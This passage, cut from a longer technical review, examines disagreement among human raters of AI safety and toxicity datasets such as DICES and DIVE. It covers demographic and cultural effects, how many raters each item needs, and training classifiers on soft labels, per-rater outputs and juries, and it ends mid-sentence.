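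Two choices in the analysis could also have affected the group differences. The quality check flagged raters who disagreed unusually often with everyone else. The team inspected their answers before excluding anyone, but may still have removed some who sincerely disagreed. The statistical model had no term for country, although the early rounds included raters in India and the last round did not, so some of the apparent effect of being South Asian may come from living in India.

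### Does country matter as well?

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* tries to separate culture from age, gender and ethnicity in eight datasets, including DIVE and part of DICES. It assigns raters to cultural zones by country, preferably the one where they were born or had lived longest. The zones come from a map of national values based on the World Values Survey and do not always follow geography. For example, the Philippines is in the "Latin America" zone.

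In six of the eight datasets, a multilevel model fitted the ratings better when it included cultural zones as well as demographics. DIVE was one of the two exceptions. All its raters lived in Britain or the United States, though many were born elsewhere.

The improvement was statistically clear but usually small. Demographics reduced the unexplained differences in raters' general strictness by an average of 5.3%, and cultural zones reduced what was left by another 4.6%. Together they leave about 90% of those differences unexplained. The largest reduction from cultural zones, 18.5%, came from a dataset in which each culture's raters judged a different set of images, which makes it hard to separate differences between raters from differences between images. Without that dataset, the average reduction from cultural zones falls to 2.7%.

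In a second analysis, the study divides the map of values into four quadrants and calls an item "culturally sensitive" if a majority of raters in exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe. One example is an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. Among raters from countries that emphasize self-expression, all five from the more traditional countries found it offensive, but none of the eight from the secular countries did. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met the definition. A rater pool without raters from the relevant quadrant would have labelled these items safe.

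The 10% figure is rough because a quadrant could count with as few as three votes. Two "unsafe" votes out of three in one quadrant and none out of three in another are enough to classify an item as culturally sensitive. If every rater in both quadrants had a one-in-three chance of calling an item unsafe, about 19% of such items would qualify by chance with three votes per quadrant. Larger panels reduce this problem for such items, but not for items on which everyone is evenly split. Only about 3% of items qualified under a definition that required more certainty. Randomly reassigning raters to quadrants and recounting would show how many items to expect from chance alone.

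### The reasons raters give

Ratings and background questions cannot show what a rater was thinking about. DIVE's optional comments offer some evidence, though they are short written remarks rather than interviews. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed all of the comments. A third of the raters wrote none, while 90 commented on more than 20 images each, so the comments over-represent raters who had something to say.

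Some raters disagreed because they interpreted the same picture differently. For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", one rater described a man covered in blood. Another pointed out that it was paint according to the prompt, but thought some people might still find the image violent. The two raters may have the same attitude to violence and differ only in how much weight they give the prompt.

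Raters also disagreed about what they were supposed to judge. The instructions told them to focus on the image, but many also judged the prompt. One wrote that the image "isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is". Some raters in DICES also seem to have judged the user instead of the chatbot.

Image quality affected judgements too. Some raters treated a distorted face as a technical fault, while others found it disturbing, and one took it as a sign of pain. Better image generators should make this kind of disagreement less common.

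Other comments reflected moral or emotional differences. A language model found moral language in 24.4% of the comments. Comments about care for others, equality or purity (a moral concern related to disgust) tended to accompany higher harm ratings. Raters also agreed less when comments mentioned care or purity, although the association was small.

In DIVE, women and men differed more in their ratings of harm to themselves than of harm to others. Wang and colleagues tested a common explanation for group differences, that people react more strongly to content about their own group. They removed 350 images that were sexual or related to gender, and the pattern hardly changed. Removing 200 images about race or nationality also made little difference to the corresponding pattern for White and other raters. Direct depictions of a rater's own group therefore do not explain the overall pattern in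 this dataset.

### Does a group predict its members?

These studies find differences between groups, but researchers disagree about how useful demographics are for predicting a person's answers. Rastogi and colleagues see demographics as a proxy for viewpoints, but Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, warn against inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. White raters may be more likely on average to call African-American English toxic, but we can't infer from this how a particular White rater will label it.

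Researchers tested whether knowing raters' demographic groups helps a model predict their labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the United States. Their basic model had a shared part that processed each comment and a separate part for each rater, which learned from that person's own labels. They then added parts shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation. For comparison, they also trained models with people assigned to groups at random.

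Adding raters' real groups to the model made no significant difference. For women's labels, the basic model scored 62.23 on a 100-point measure that gives "toxic" and "non-toxic" equal weight, compared with 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random ones. The random groups serve as a control because a larger model can improve just by having more parameters. Every version had already learned from each rater's own labels, so the experiment shows only that group membership adds little when those labels are available. It may still be useful when they aren't, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group averages can help as a starting point.

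In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual raters' labels in five datasets, including DICES-350. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, ethnicity and education), an identification number, or both.

When the model already had other labels from the same raters, demographics improved its predictions, but the raters' identification numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identification numbers didn't improve the predictions further. When the model had no other labels from the raters, demographics barely helped.

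Most of the improvement from demographic details came from raters whose combination of details was unique in the data. If only one rater is a Latina woman in her early forties with a college degree, those details identify her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Latina women. The model did not improve consistently or substantially for raters with common profiles.

This is strong evidence against assuming that a model trained with demographic descriptions has learned how groups think, but weaker evidence that no such patterns exist. DICES-350 has only about 100 raters, and a model can hardly learn what a combination of four traits means from one or two people. All the raters lived in the United States, and the experiments used only four traits. In 2023, by contrast, Eve Fleisig and colleagues found that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings,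 while identification numbers made them worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences in the data and the type of model may explain the conflict.

### Learning from a person's earlier answers

PluriHarms also tests whether a person's own ratings help predict their other ratings. Li and colleagues gave language models ratings for 100 of the prompts and asked them to predict ratings for the other 50. In one condition, the models were given one rater's own scores, and in another, the average scores of all the raters. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.20 means 20 points on the original scale.

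| Model | What it received | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The rater's own scores | 0.196 |
| GPT-4.1 | A summary of the rater's values, inferred from those scores | 0.233 |
| GPT-4.1 | All raters' average scores | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1 | No scores | 0.263 |
| Random guessing | – | 0.386 |

GPT-5 did about as well as GPT-4.1, with errors of 0.195 using the rater's own scores and 0.256 using the averages.

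In every condition, the error is the distance between the model's prediction and each individual's rating, averaged over all the raters. If half the raters give a prompt 30 and half give it 70, a model that predicts the average of 50 still has an error of 0.20, or 20 points. The errors, including the 0.254, therefore do not measure how well the models predict the crowd's average. The comparison shows that a person's own scores predict that person's other answers better than the crowd's average does.

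The improvement of about six points may also come simply from learning how strictly each person rates. If someone's 100 scores rarely go above 60, a model can lower all its predictions for that person without learning anything about their values. Comparing its results with a forecast that only adjusts each prompt's average score for the rater's general strictness would show how much more the model had learned.

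### Which claims are compatible?

A real difference between groups can be almost useless for predicting individuals. Suppose 48% of women and 40% of men call a reply unsafe. A survey of 1,000 women and 1,000 men would easily detect that gap. But since fewer than half of either group call the reply unsafe, the best guess for any individual is "not unsafe", regardless of gender.

Group membership does help predict ratings on an item with a much larger gap between groups. For the "lynching tree" conversation, guessing "unsafe" for every Black rater and "not unsafe" for every White rater would be right about 67% of the time if the groups were equally large, compared with 53% for the best single guess for everyone. But the guess based on race would still be wrong for about a third of raters, and the improvement would barely show in a test that averages over hundreds of less divisive items.

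A team can therefore recruit raters from many groups without inferring anyone's view from their group. A more varied pool can reveal disagreements that a narrow one would miss. The findings fit less well with the claim that a demographic profile can replace a person's judgement. They also do not support the claim that background is irrelevant once a team has enough raters. If a pool contains almost nobody from a group that sees a particular item differently, adding more people like those already in it will not reveal the difference.

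## How many raters does each item need?

Even a well-mixed pool gives unreliable answers if too few of its members see each item. Suppose 60% of a population would call a certain chatbot reply safe and 40% would call it unsafe. A panel of five people drawn at random returns the minority's answer if at most two of them say "safe". The probability of that is

$$\sum_{s=0}^{2}\binom{5}{s}\,0.6^{s}\,0.4^{5-s} = 0.010+0.077+0.230 \approx 0.32$$

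So about 32% of such panels would label the reply "unsafe", even though no rater made a mistake. If a project keeps the share of "safe" votes instead of the majority label, that share is also imprecise when there are few raters. With K raters, its standard error, roughly its typical distance from the true 60%, is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/K}$, which is 0.22 for five raters and 0.05 for 100.

| Raters (K) | Chance of a majority for "unsafe" | Standard error of the share | Average entropy of the votes (true value 0.97) |
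|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 32% | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 25% | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 15% | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 101 | 2% | 0.05 | 0.96 |

Precision improves slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many raters. Clear items need far fewer raters than contested ones. If 95% of the population would call a reply safe, the majority of a five-person panel will be wrong about once in 900 times. But a team doesn't know in advance which items are clear.

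### Small panels make items look less divided

The last column of the table shows that entropy, the measure of how split an item is, comes out too low on average. Three raters can only split 3–0 or 2–1, which give entropies of 0 and 0.92. The true value is 0.97, so every possible panel of three understates the disagreement. Larger panels can err in either direction, but the errors are larger on the low side. With ten raters, a 6–4 split gives the true value, a 5–5 split is 0.03 too high, and a 7–3 split is 0.09 too low.

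Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, uses a standard approximation for the average error. With M labels in use and K raters, it is

$$E[\hat{H}] - H \approx -\frac{M-1}{2K\ln 2}$$

For two labels and three raters, this gives −0.24 bits, somewhat smaller in size than the actual −0.31. For five labels and three raters, it gives almost −1 bit. The error matters when researchers use disagreement to estimate the best a classifier could do. Inoshita studied emotion labels with an average of 3.4 raters per text. Estimates of the share of a classifier's errors due to human disagreement ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the method.

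Adding the missing entropy back corrects the average but does not reveal which items are contested. Three raters who all agree may have judged a plainly safe reply or the 60/40 reply above, on which panels of three are unanimous 28% of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how closely the entropy from small random panels tracks the entropy from all raters, using sentence pairs that had 100 raters each. The correlation was 0.44 for panels of three, 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for 20.

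Kohli also trained classifiers on the vote shares from panels of different sizes. The table shows each panel size's improvement over training on majority labels, as a share of the improvement with 100 raters.

| Raters per item | Matching the raters' shares | Ranking items by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The pattern was similar on DICES-990, where three raters gave 90% of the possible improvement in matching shares but only 62% in ranking. Ten raters may therefore be enough to train a classifier to predict shares, but finding the contested items takes 20 to 50. Kohli used the same items throughout, so these figures don't show whether a team should pay for more raters or more items.

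Linking disagreement to groups of raters takes even more care. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) measured how much polarization (votes forming separate peaks) they could attribute to groups such as women or Black raters. They concluded that 20 raters per item are enough, because adding more made their estimates only slightly steadier. But their measure needs at least three raters from a group, and a group that makes up a tenth of the pool would supply only two of the 20 on average. Their evidence for larger panels also comes only from DICES, where most items showed little polarization.

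### More items cannot make up for too few raters

A test set usually has a fixed budget of N × K ratings, so each extra rater per item means fewer items. To see the effect, suppose the same K raters score all N items for harm, as in DICES-350. In the notation of Chew and colleagues, rater $i$'s score for item $j$ is

$$Y_{ij} = \mu_j + \rho_i + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the item's shared value, $\rho_i$ is the rater's general strictness and $e_{ij}$ is the rest, including the rater's particular view of this item. Averaging all the scores gives

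$$\bar{Y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \mu_j + \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \rho_i + \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j} e_{ij}$$

If the three parts are independent, their variances add. The average of N independent values has 1/N of the variance of a single value, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_\mu}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_\rho}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{NK}$$

The middle term doesn't contain N. If the same five raters label every item and happen to be unusually strict, the average score will be too high no matter how many items the team adds.

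For example, on a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation might be 20 for differences between items, 10 for differences in raters' strictness, and 20 for the remaining variation.

| Items | Raters | Item term | Rater term | Interaction term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.4 | 100 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
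| 10,000 | 5 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.01 | 4.5 |

The first four rows all use 1,000 ratings. The last uses 50,000 and is still less precise than 50 items with 20 raters.

If each rating instead comes from a different person, strictness averages out over all NK ratings, and the rater term becomes $\sigma^2_\rho/(NK)$. With 1,000 items and 1,000 people, each giving one rating, the standard error is about 0.9. Most crowdsourced projects fall between these extremes, because each person judges a batch of items. The precision of an average score therefore depends on the total number of raters as well as the number who rate each item.

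### Simulations of model comparisons

Developers often use a test set to decide which of two models is closer to human judgement. Homan and colleagues simulated such comparisons in their 2024 study of ratings per item, since no public dataset has enough ratings to try every combination of N and K. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings, including toxicity ratings of 107,620 social media comments and offensiveness ratings of 3,057 tweets, and used them to generate artificial human ratings. They also simulated two models. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the artificial human ratings, and model B from a slightly distorted one. A good test set should show that A is better, with a difference too large to put down to chance (a p-value below 0.05).

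One of their measures was the average absolute gap between a model's mean score and the raters' mean score for each item. On a fixed budget, this measure separated the models more reliably with more raters per item, and Homan and colleagues suggest that as many as 100 could help. With 1,000 items, reaching significance took at least 25 raters per item. But both of these datasets have only five ratings per item, so the results for 100 depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

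The 60/40 reply shows why a measure of distance needs many answers. Suppose model A would call the reply safe 60% of the time, matching the population, and model B would do so 70% of the time. The table gives each model's average distance from the share of raters who said "safe".

| | Model A, five raters | Model B, five raters | Model A, 100 raters | Model B, 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives as many answers as there are raters | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
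| Model states its share directly | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

With five answers on each side, noise hides almost all of the difference between the models. But part of that noise comes from the models, and in these simulations increasing K also adds answers from each model. Extra model answers cost little and need no extra raters.

This can reverse the best choice. Suppose a budget of 1,000 ratings covers items like this one. If the models give sampled answers, ten items with 100 raters each separate the models by about 2 standard errors, while 200 items with five raters each separate them by only 0.3. If the models output their shares directly, the figures are about 3.5 and 4.9, so more items work better. The example covers only one kind of item and one kind of flaw, but it suggests that a team should sample its models thoroughly before paying for larger panels.

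*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to answers in categories, using five datasets and up to 500 raters per item. On every dataset, at least one measure could separate the models with 1,000 ratings or fewer. For DICES, total variation, which compares full distributions, needed only 500 ratings and worked best with 80 raters per item. Accuracy against the majority vote needed 1,000 ratings and worked best with one rater per item.

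A budget of 500 ratings, with 80 raters per item, covers only about six conversations. Six can be enough in the simulation because model B is a little worse on items of every kind. A real model may fail only on questions about medicines or only in one language, and six conversations would probably miss that. Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks* that one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. That advice fits measures of the full distribution, but not the result for accuracy on DICES.

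### Keeping track of who gave each rating

The simulations described so far treat every rating as coming from a new person, which removes the shared strictness in the variance formula. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) instead resampled real ratings from three datasets that identify the raters. For DICES-350, it compared drawing one set of raters for all conversations with drawing new raters for each conversation.

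Keeping the same raters made the models harder to tell apart. The table shows results for the smallest budget that reached significance when the researchers randomly altered 30% of model B's answers.

| Measure on DICES-350 | Budget | Best K, new raters for each item | Best K, same raters throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in shares | 1,000 | 40 (p = 0.020) | 100 (p = 0.032) |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 1,000 | 40 (p = 0.026) | 100 (p = 0.037) |
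| Accuracy | 5,000 | 40 (p = 0.019) | 40 (p = 0.045) |

The move from 40 to 100 raters agrees with the variance formula, since only more raters can reduce the effect of shared strictness. The exact numbers are less certain. The researchers tested no panel larger than 100, so the best size could be higher. They estimated each p-value from 1,000 simulations, which leaves an error of about half a percentage point, and then picked the panel size with the lowest p-value out of 15. The best K did not change for several other measures.

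The required budget also depends heavily on how different the models are. When the researchers altered 20% of model B's answers instead of 30%, the average gap in shares needed 2,500 ratings to reach significance with the same raters throughout. Accuracy did not reach significance even with 50,000 ratings.

### Why one rating per item worked for translation

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) recommended the opposite in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They studied 181 documents translated from English into German by 15 systems and into Chinese by 13. Three professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and a formula turned the errors into a score. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings.

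They measured how often a repeat study would agree with the first on every pair of systems that the first had found significantly different. For the same total number of ratings, results were consistently more stable with one rating per translation than with two per translation on half as many documents.

Much of the conflict disappears once it is clear what each study estimates. Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems by their average scores, and in these simulations the same translator judged every system's version of a document. A strict translator lowers all of those scores together, so strictness cancels out when comparing two systems. The variance of the difference between their averages is then

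$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_B) = \frac{\sigma^2_D}{N} + \frac{2\sigma^2_e}{NK}$$

where $\sigma^2_D$ is how much the true gap between the systems varies from document to document. On a fixed budget, NK stays the same, so only the first term depends on how the team divides its ratings. It is smallest when N is as large as possible, which means one rating per item. Averages also let errors on different items cancel, whereas a distance from the raters' distribution counts every error as positive, so noise on each item accumulates.

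The formula assumes that no translator favours a particular system. Such a preference doesn't average out, and only using more translators would reduce its effect. The recommendation also depends on assigning all versions of a document to the same person, which about doubled stability for German compared with unrestricted assignment. Riley and colleagues caution that they had trained experts and no more than three ratings per item, so the result may not carry over to untrained crowds.

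### Two ways to spend 3,000 ratings

At DIVE's 45 cents or so per judgement, 3,000 ratings cost about $1,350. Suppose one team wants to know which of two chatbots gives unsafe replies less often, and another wants to know how divided people are about each reply. For the first team, assume that the true gap between the chatbots varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that single votes vary around each reply's true share of unsafe votes with a variance of 0.15. For the second, assume a reply on which people split 60/40. The margins below are 95% margins of error.

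| Plan | Gap between two chatbots | Share of "unsafe" votes on one reply |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: 3,000 replies (two to each of 1,500 prompts), one rating each | ±3 percentage points | No useful estimate |
| Depth: 60 replies (two to each of 30 prompts), 50 ratings each | ±11 percentage points | ±14 percentage points |

The first team should choose breadth, have the same person judge both replies to a prompt, and spread the work over many people. If raters differ by about 10 points in how much they favour one chatbot over the other, the margin of error is about 4 points with 100 raters sharing the work and 9 points with five.

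The second team needs many raters per item, and even 50 give only a rough picture of how groups differ. With 25 raters in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups for one reply is about 27 points. The team would probably notice a gap as large as the 34-point one between Black and White raters on the "lynching tree" conversation in DICES, but would usually miss a 10-point gap. Reducing the margin of error to 10 points would take about 185 raters in each group.

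## How can a classifier learn from split labels?

Even a team with 50 ratings per item loses most of that information if it trains a safety classifier only on the majority label. The team can instead train the classifier to predict the share of votes for each label, each rater's individual label, or the verdict of a panel the team has chosen.

### Training on the shares

A classifier gives each category a probability. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a *loss*, a number that grows as the probabilities fit the label less well. The standard loss is *cross-entropy*:

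$$H(p,q) = -\sum_c p_c \ln q_c$$

where $p_c$ is the label's share for category $c$ and $q_c$ is the classifier's probability. A hard label puts the whole share on one category, so for a reply that 55 of 100 raters call safe and 45 call unsafe, the loss is $-\ln q_{\text{safe}}$. With the soft label, it is $-0.55 \ln q_{\text{safe}} - 0.45 \ln q_{\text{unsafe}}$.

| Classifier's probability of "safe" | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
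|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.598 | 0.688 |
| 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.782 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 2.078 |

The hard-label loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more certain, but the soft-label loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.55 and three times as large at 0.99.

Even the lowest soft-label loss is above zero. That minimum is the entropy of the votes (here with natural logarithms), and anything above it is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

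$$H(p,q) = H(p) + \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

KL divergence is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the raters' shares, and 1.39 for the classifier that is 99% certain. Researchers also use KL divergence to score trained classifiers.

Soft labels don't require a new kind of network. The soft-label loss equals the average of the hard-label loss over the 100 votes, so a team could also keep each vote as its own training example.

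Majority labels from small panels happen to preserve some disagreement. Suppose a dataset contains many similar replies, each of which 45% of people would call unsafe. If three people judge each reply, about 43% of the replies will be labelled "unsafe". A classifier that can't tell these replies apart will learn a probability near 0.43, close to the true 0.45. With 101 raters per reply, only about 16% will be labelled "unsafe", so the classifier will learn a probability near 0.16. Adding raters makes the majority labels more reliable, but it can move the classifier's probabilities further from the share of people who would call a reply unsafe.

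Soft labels also let an operator choose a cut-off later, for example by blocking at 0.3 in a children's app and at 0.6 elsewhere. But a probability of 0.45 could mean either that the classifier has learned that people disagree about such replies, or that it has too little data on a slang term that every rater would judge the same way.

### A separate output for each rater

The share of raters who object to each post doesn't show whether the same people object each time. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained a single network to predict each rater's labels. A shared part, based on the early language model BERT, turns a post into 768 numbers. A small separate part for each rater turns those numbers into that person's predicted label. Training on a post adjusts the shared part and the separate parts for the raters who judged it, so the predictions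 for one rater also draw on everyone else's labels. To give a single answer, the network takes a majority vote of all the predicted labels.

The main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. A pool of 18 raters had marked them as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. The table compares the models' answers with those of the majority of raters. *Precision* is the percentage of flagged posts that the majority considered hateful, *recall* is the percentage of hateful posts that the model flagged, and *F1* combines the two.

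| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| A separate network for each rater | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 |
| A shared network with one output per rater | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |

The shared network had the best F1 and took 22 minutes to train, compared with 158 minutes for the separate networks. But the network trained on majority labels caught more of the hateful posts, which may matter more to a moderator. The table shows each model at only one cut-off, so we can't tell from it which is better overall.

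The spread of the 18 predictions also matched the raters' disagreement better than the majority-label network's probabilities did. On a scale from 0 to 0.25, the spread averaged 0.170 when the shared network was wrong and 0.049 when it was right, so a platform could use the spread to choose posts for human review. But an ordinary network without an output for each rater did about as well when Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained it to predict the amount of disagreement directly.

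### Predicting a panel's verdict

An operator may not want the majority of the original rater pool to decide. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator specify a jury instead, such as six women and six men. Its model predicts how each rater in the dataset would score a new comment, based on the text, the rater's identity and the groups the rater belongs to. It then draws many juries that fit the specification and averages the predicted scores within each. The verdict is the median of those averages, which limits the effect of a few badly predicted raters.

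Suppose one group of raters would give a comment an average toxicity score of 0.8 and another would give it 1.4, on a scale from 0 to 4 where scores above 1 count as toxic. A jury with nine members from the more lenient group and three from the stricter one averages (9 × 0.8 + 3 × 1.4) / 12 = 0.95, so the comment is acceptable. Replacing two of the nine with members of the stricter group raises the average to 1.05, which makes the comment toxic. The software can search for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that reverses the verdict.

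Gordon and colleagues trained the model on 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from a pool of 17,280 raters. When it used only the text, its predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.90 points. Adding the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their identities as well reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement came from information about individuals, as in the experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues. The text-only model was least accurate for Black raters, with an error of 1.12, which the full model reduced to 0.65. Other methods do not always produce such gains. In *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) found that training on varied labels improved fairness under certain configurations.

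Gordon and colleagues tested whole juries on 550 comments, each rated by ten people. The model's prediction of the ten raters' average was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for a standard classifier. Part of this gain comes from information about who rated each comment, which the standard classifier lacked.

They also invited online moderators to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times the original rater pool's share of non-White members, and they changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. Whether the new decisions were better depends on who ought to sit on the jury.

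### Scoring without a single right answer

Accuracy against the majority label does not measure most of what these methods are meant to improve. The table compares three hypothetical classifiers on the 55/45 reply. The distance is total variation, and the last column counts how many of the 100 raters' individual votes each classifier predicts wrongly.

| Classifier | Matches the majority? | Distance from the raters' shares | Raters predicted wrongly |
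|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that the reply is safe | Yes | 0.45 | 45 |
| Gives "safe" a probability of 0.55 | Yes | 0 | 45 |
| Predicts each rater, with 10 mistakes in each direction | Yes | 0 | 20 |

All three classifiers are equally accurate when scored against the majority answer. The distance shows that the first classifier is overconfident, but only the error per rater shows the advantage of predicting each person's answer. A classifier can predict the shares perfectly and still be wrong about 45 people if it has to predict the same answer for everyone.

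The scoring method can greatly affect how good a real system appears. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 by the usual method but only 0.73 when the scoring accounted for raters outside the majority. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Results for agreed and disputed items should also be reported separately, because many easy items can hide failures on the disputed ones. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, did this for five questions about 300 TikTok posts. For questions with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.667, they scored models against the majority answer. For the others, they compared the share of "yes" answers over five runs of a model with the share among raters, using measures such as the *Brier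 score*, the average squared gap between the two shares.

Google's Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters both had an F1 of 0.95 on whether a post was political, a question with high agreement among raters. Raters agreed less on whether a post was intolerant, and on that question the smaller model had a Brier score of 0.17 and the larger one 0.31 (lower is better). The larger model did worse than always answering "50%", which would score at most 0.25. But Ruiz and colleagues grouped the results by question, so the "disagreement" results include many posts on which raters may have agreed. Grouping the posts by how their raters voted would give a clearer test, provided each post has enough votes.

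### When do soft labels improve accuracy?

Soft labels can improve accuracy because they give narrow majorities less influence on training than wide ones. A hard label from a 51/49 vote affects training as much as one from a 98/2 vote, even though another panel could easily have reversed the 51/49 result. But accuracy changes only if the classifier's top answer changes, so lowering its probability of "safe" from 0.99 to 0.55 has no effect on accuracy.

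*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label on three datasets, using the same type of network for both.

| Task | Raters per item | Accuracy, hard → soft | KL divergence, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| Objects in ambiguous photographs | 50 | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |
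| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |

Soft labels brought the predicted probabilities closer to the share of raters who chose each label on all three tasks, but improved accuracy on only one. In Singh and colleagues' results, KL divergence fell by 32% for the photographs and by 13% and 16% for the other two tasks. That is an average of about 20%, not the 32% they report.

Some of that reduction comes from the choice of measure, because soft-label training minimises KL divergence and hard-label training doesn't. A developer might get part of the same benefit by moving a hard-label classifier's probabilities closer to an even split on every item after training. That adjustment would do less to help the classifier identify which items divide people. On the sentence task, the correlation between the classifier's entropy and the raters' entropy rose from 0.13 to 0.28 with soft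 labels but remained weak.

Collecting more ratings can also correct wrong labels, so gains that older studies attributed to soft labels could have come from these corrections. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They collected about six new judgements per image for a set of handwritten digits and a set of artificial ones, which a program had made by blending two numerals. For each digit from 0 to 9, raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the image could show it. The new majority label differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten images and 33% of the artificial ones.

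The researchers first replaced the original labels with the new majority's choice, then replaced those with soft labels. The table gives the change in accuracy at each step, in percentage points, across three small networks.

| Images | From new majority labels | From soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, raters agreed | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Handwritten, raters disagreed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
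| Artificial, raters agreed | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Artificial, raters disagreed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Without the intermediate step, the large gains from corrected labels on the agreed artificial images would have looked like a benefit of soft labels. Soft labels also helped by themselves. Their larger effect was on *calibration*, which here means how well the probabilities matched the raters' judgements. Soft labels reduced the best network's KL divergence from 1.66 to 0.67 on disputed handwritten images but made almost no difference on agreed ones.

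The artificial digits came with soft labels from another model, so human and model uncertainty could be compared as training targets. On disputed images, networks trained on the model's labels scored 77% to 88% when tested against those labels, but 54% to 56% against the human majority. Networks trained on human soft labels scored 60% to 65% against that majority. Scoring each network against labels from the same source as its training labels would have made the networks trained on the model's labels look better, even though they agreed less with the human majority.

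Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that about six labels per image are enough to improve calibration substantially. Earlier work used 50, and they didn't test whether that many would improve it further. They also warn that results for digits may not apply to language. A digit has an intended answer, which a rude remark may not have.

### A failure on hate speech

Soft labels did not improve accuracy on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three raters labeled each post hateful, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that raters disagreed on about half the posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, every vote was either "hateful" or "offensive". When two raters chose different labels for one of these posts, the words they had highlighted as reasons usually overlapped substantially, which makes careless reading a less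 likely explanation for the disagreement.

The researchers trained three versions of BERT: one on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with a separate output for each of the 106 raters who had judged at least 50 training posts. In the last row of the table, confidence is the probability a model gave to its wrong answer.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
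| Accuracy, raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Confidence when wrong about a hateful/offensive split | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The model trained on majority labels was overconfident, so a platform that sent human moderators only the posts on which the model's confidence was below 0.7 would miss many of the model's errors. The other two models were less confident when wrong, although averaging 106 outputs tends to lower confidence on correct answers too.

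Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changing the training method can't solve the problem and that teams must change how they collect labels. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they measured success on disputed posts by accuracy against a majority of three. Suppose there are two possible answers and a share $p$ of the population prefers the more popular one. A panel of three splits 2–1 in favour of that answer with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, and against it with probability $3p(1-p)^2$. Among the split panels, the popular answer therefore wins a share of exactly

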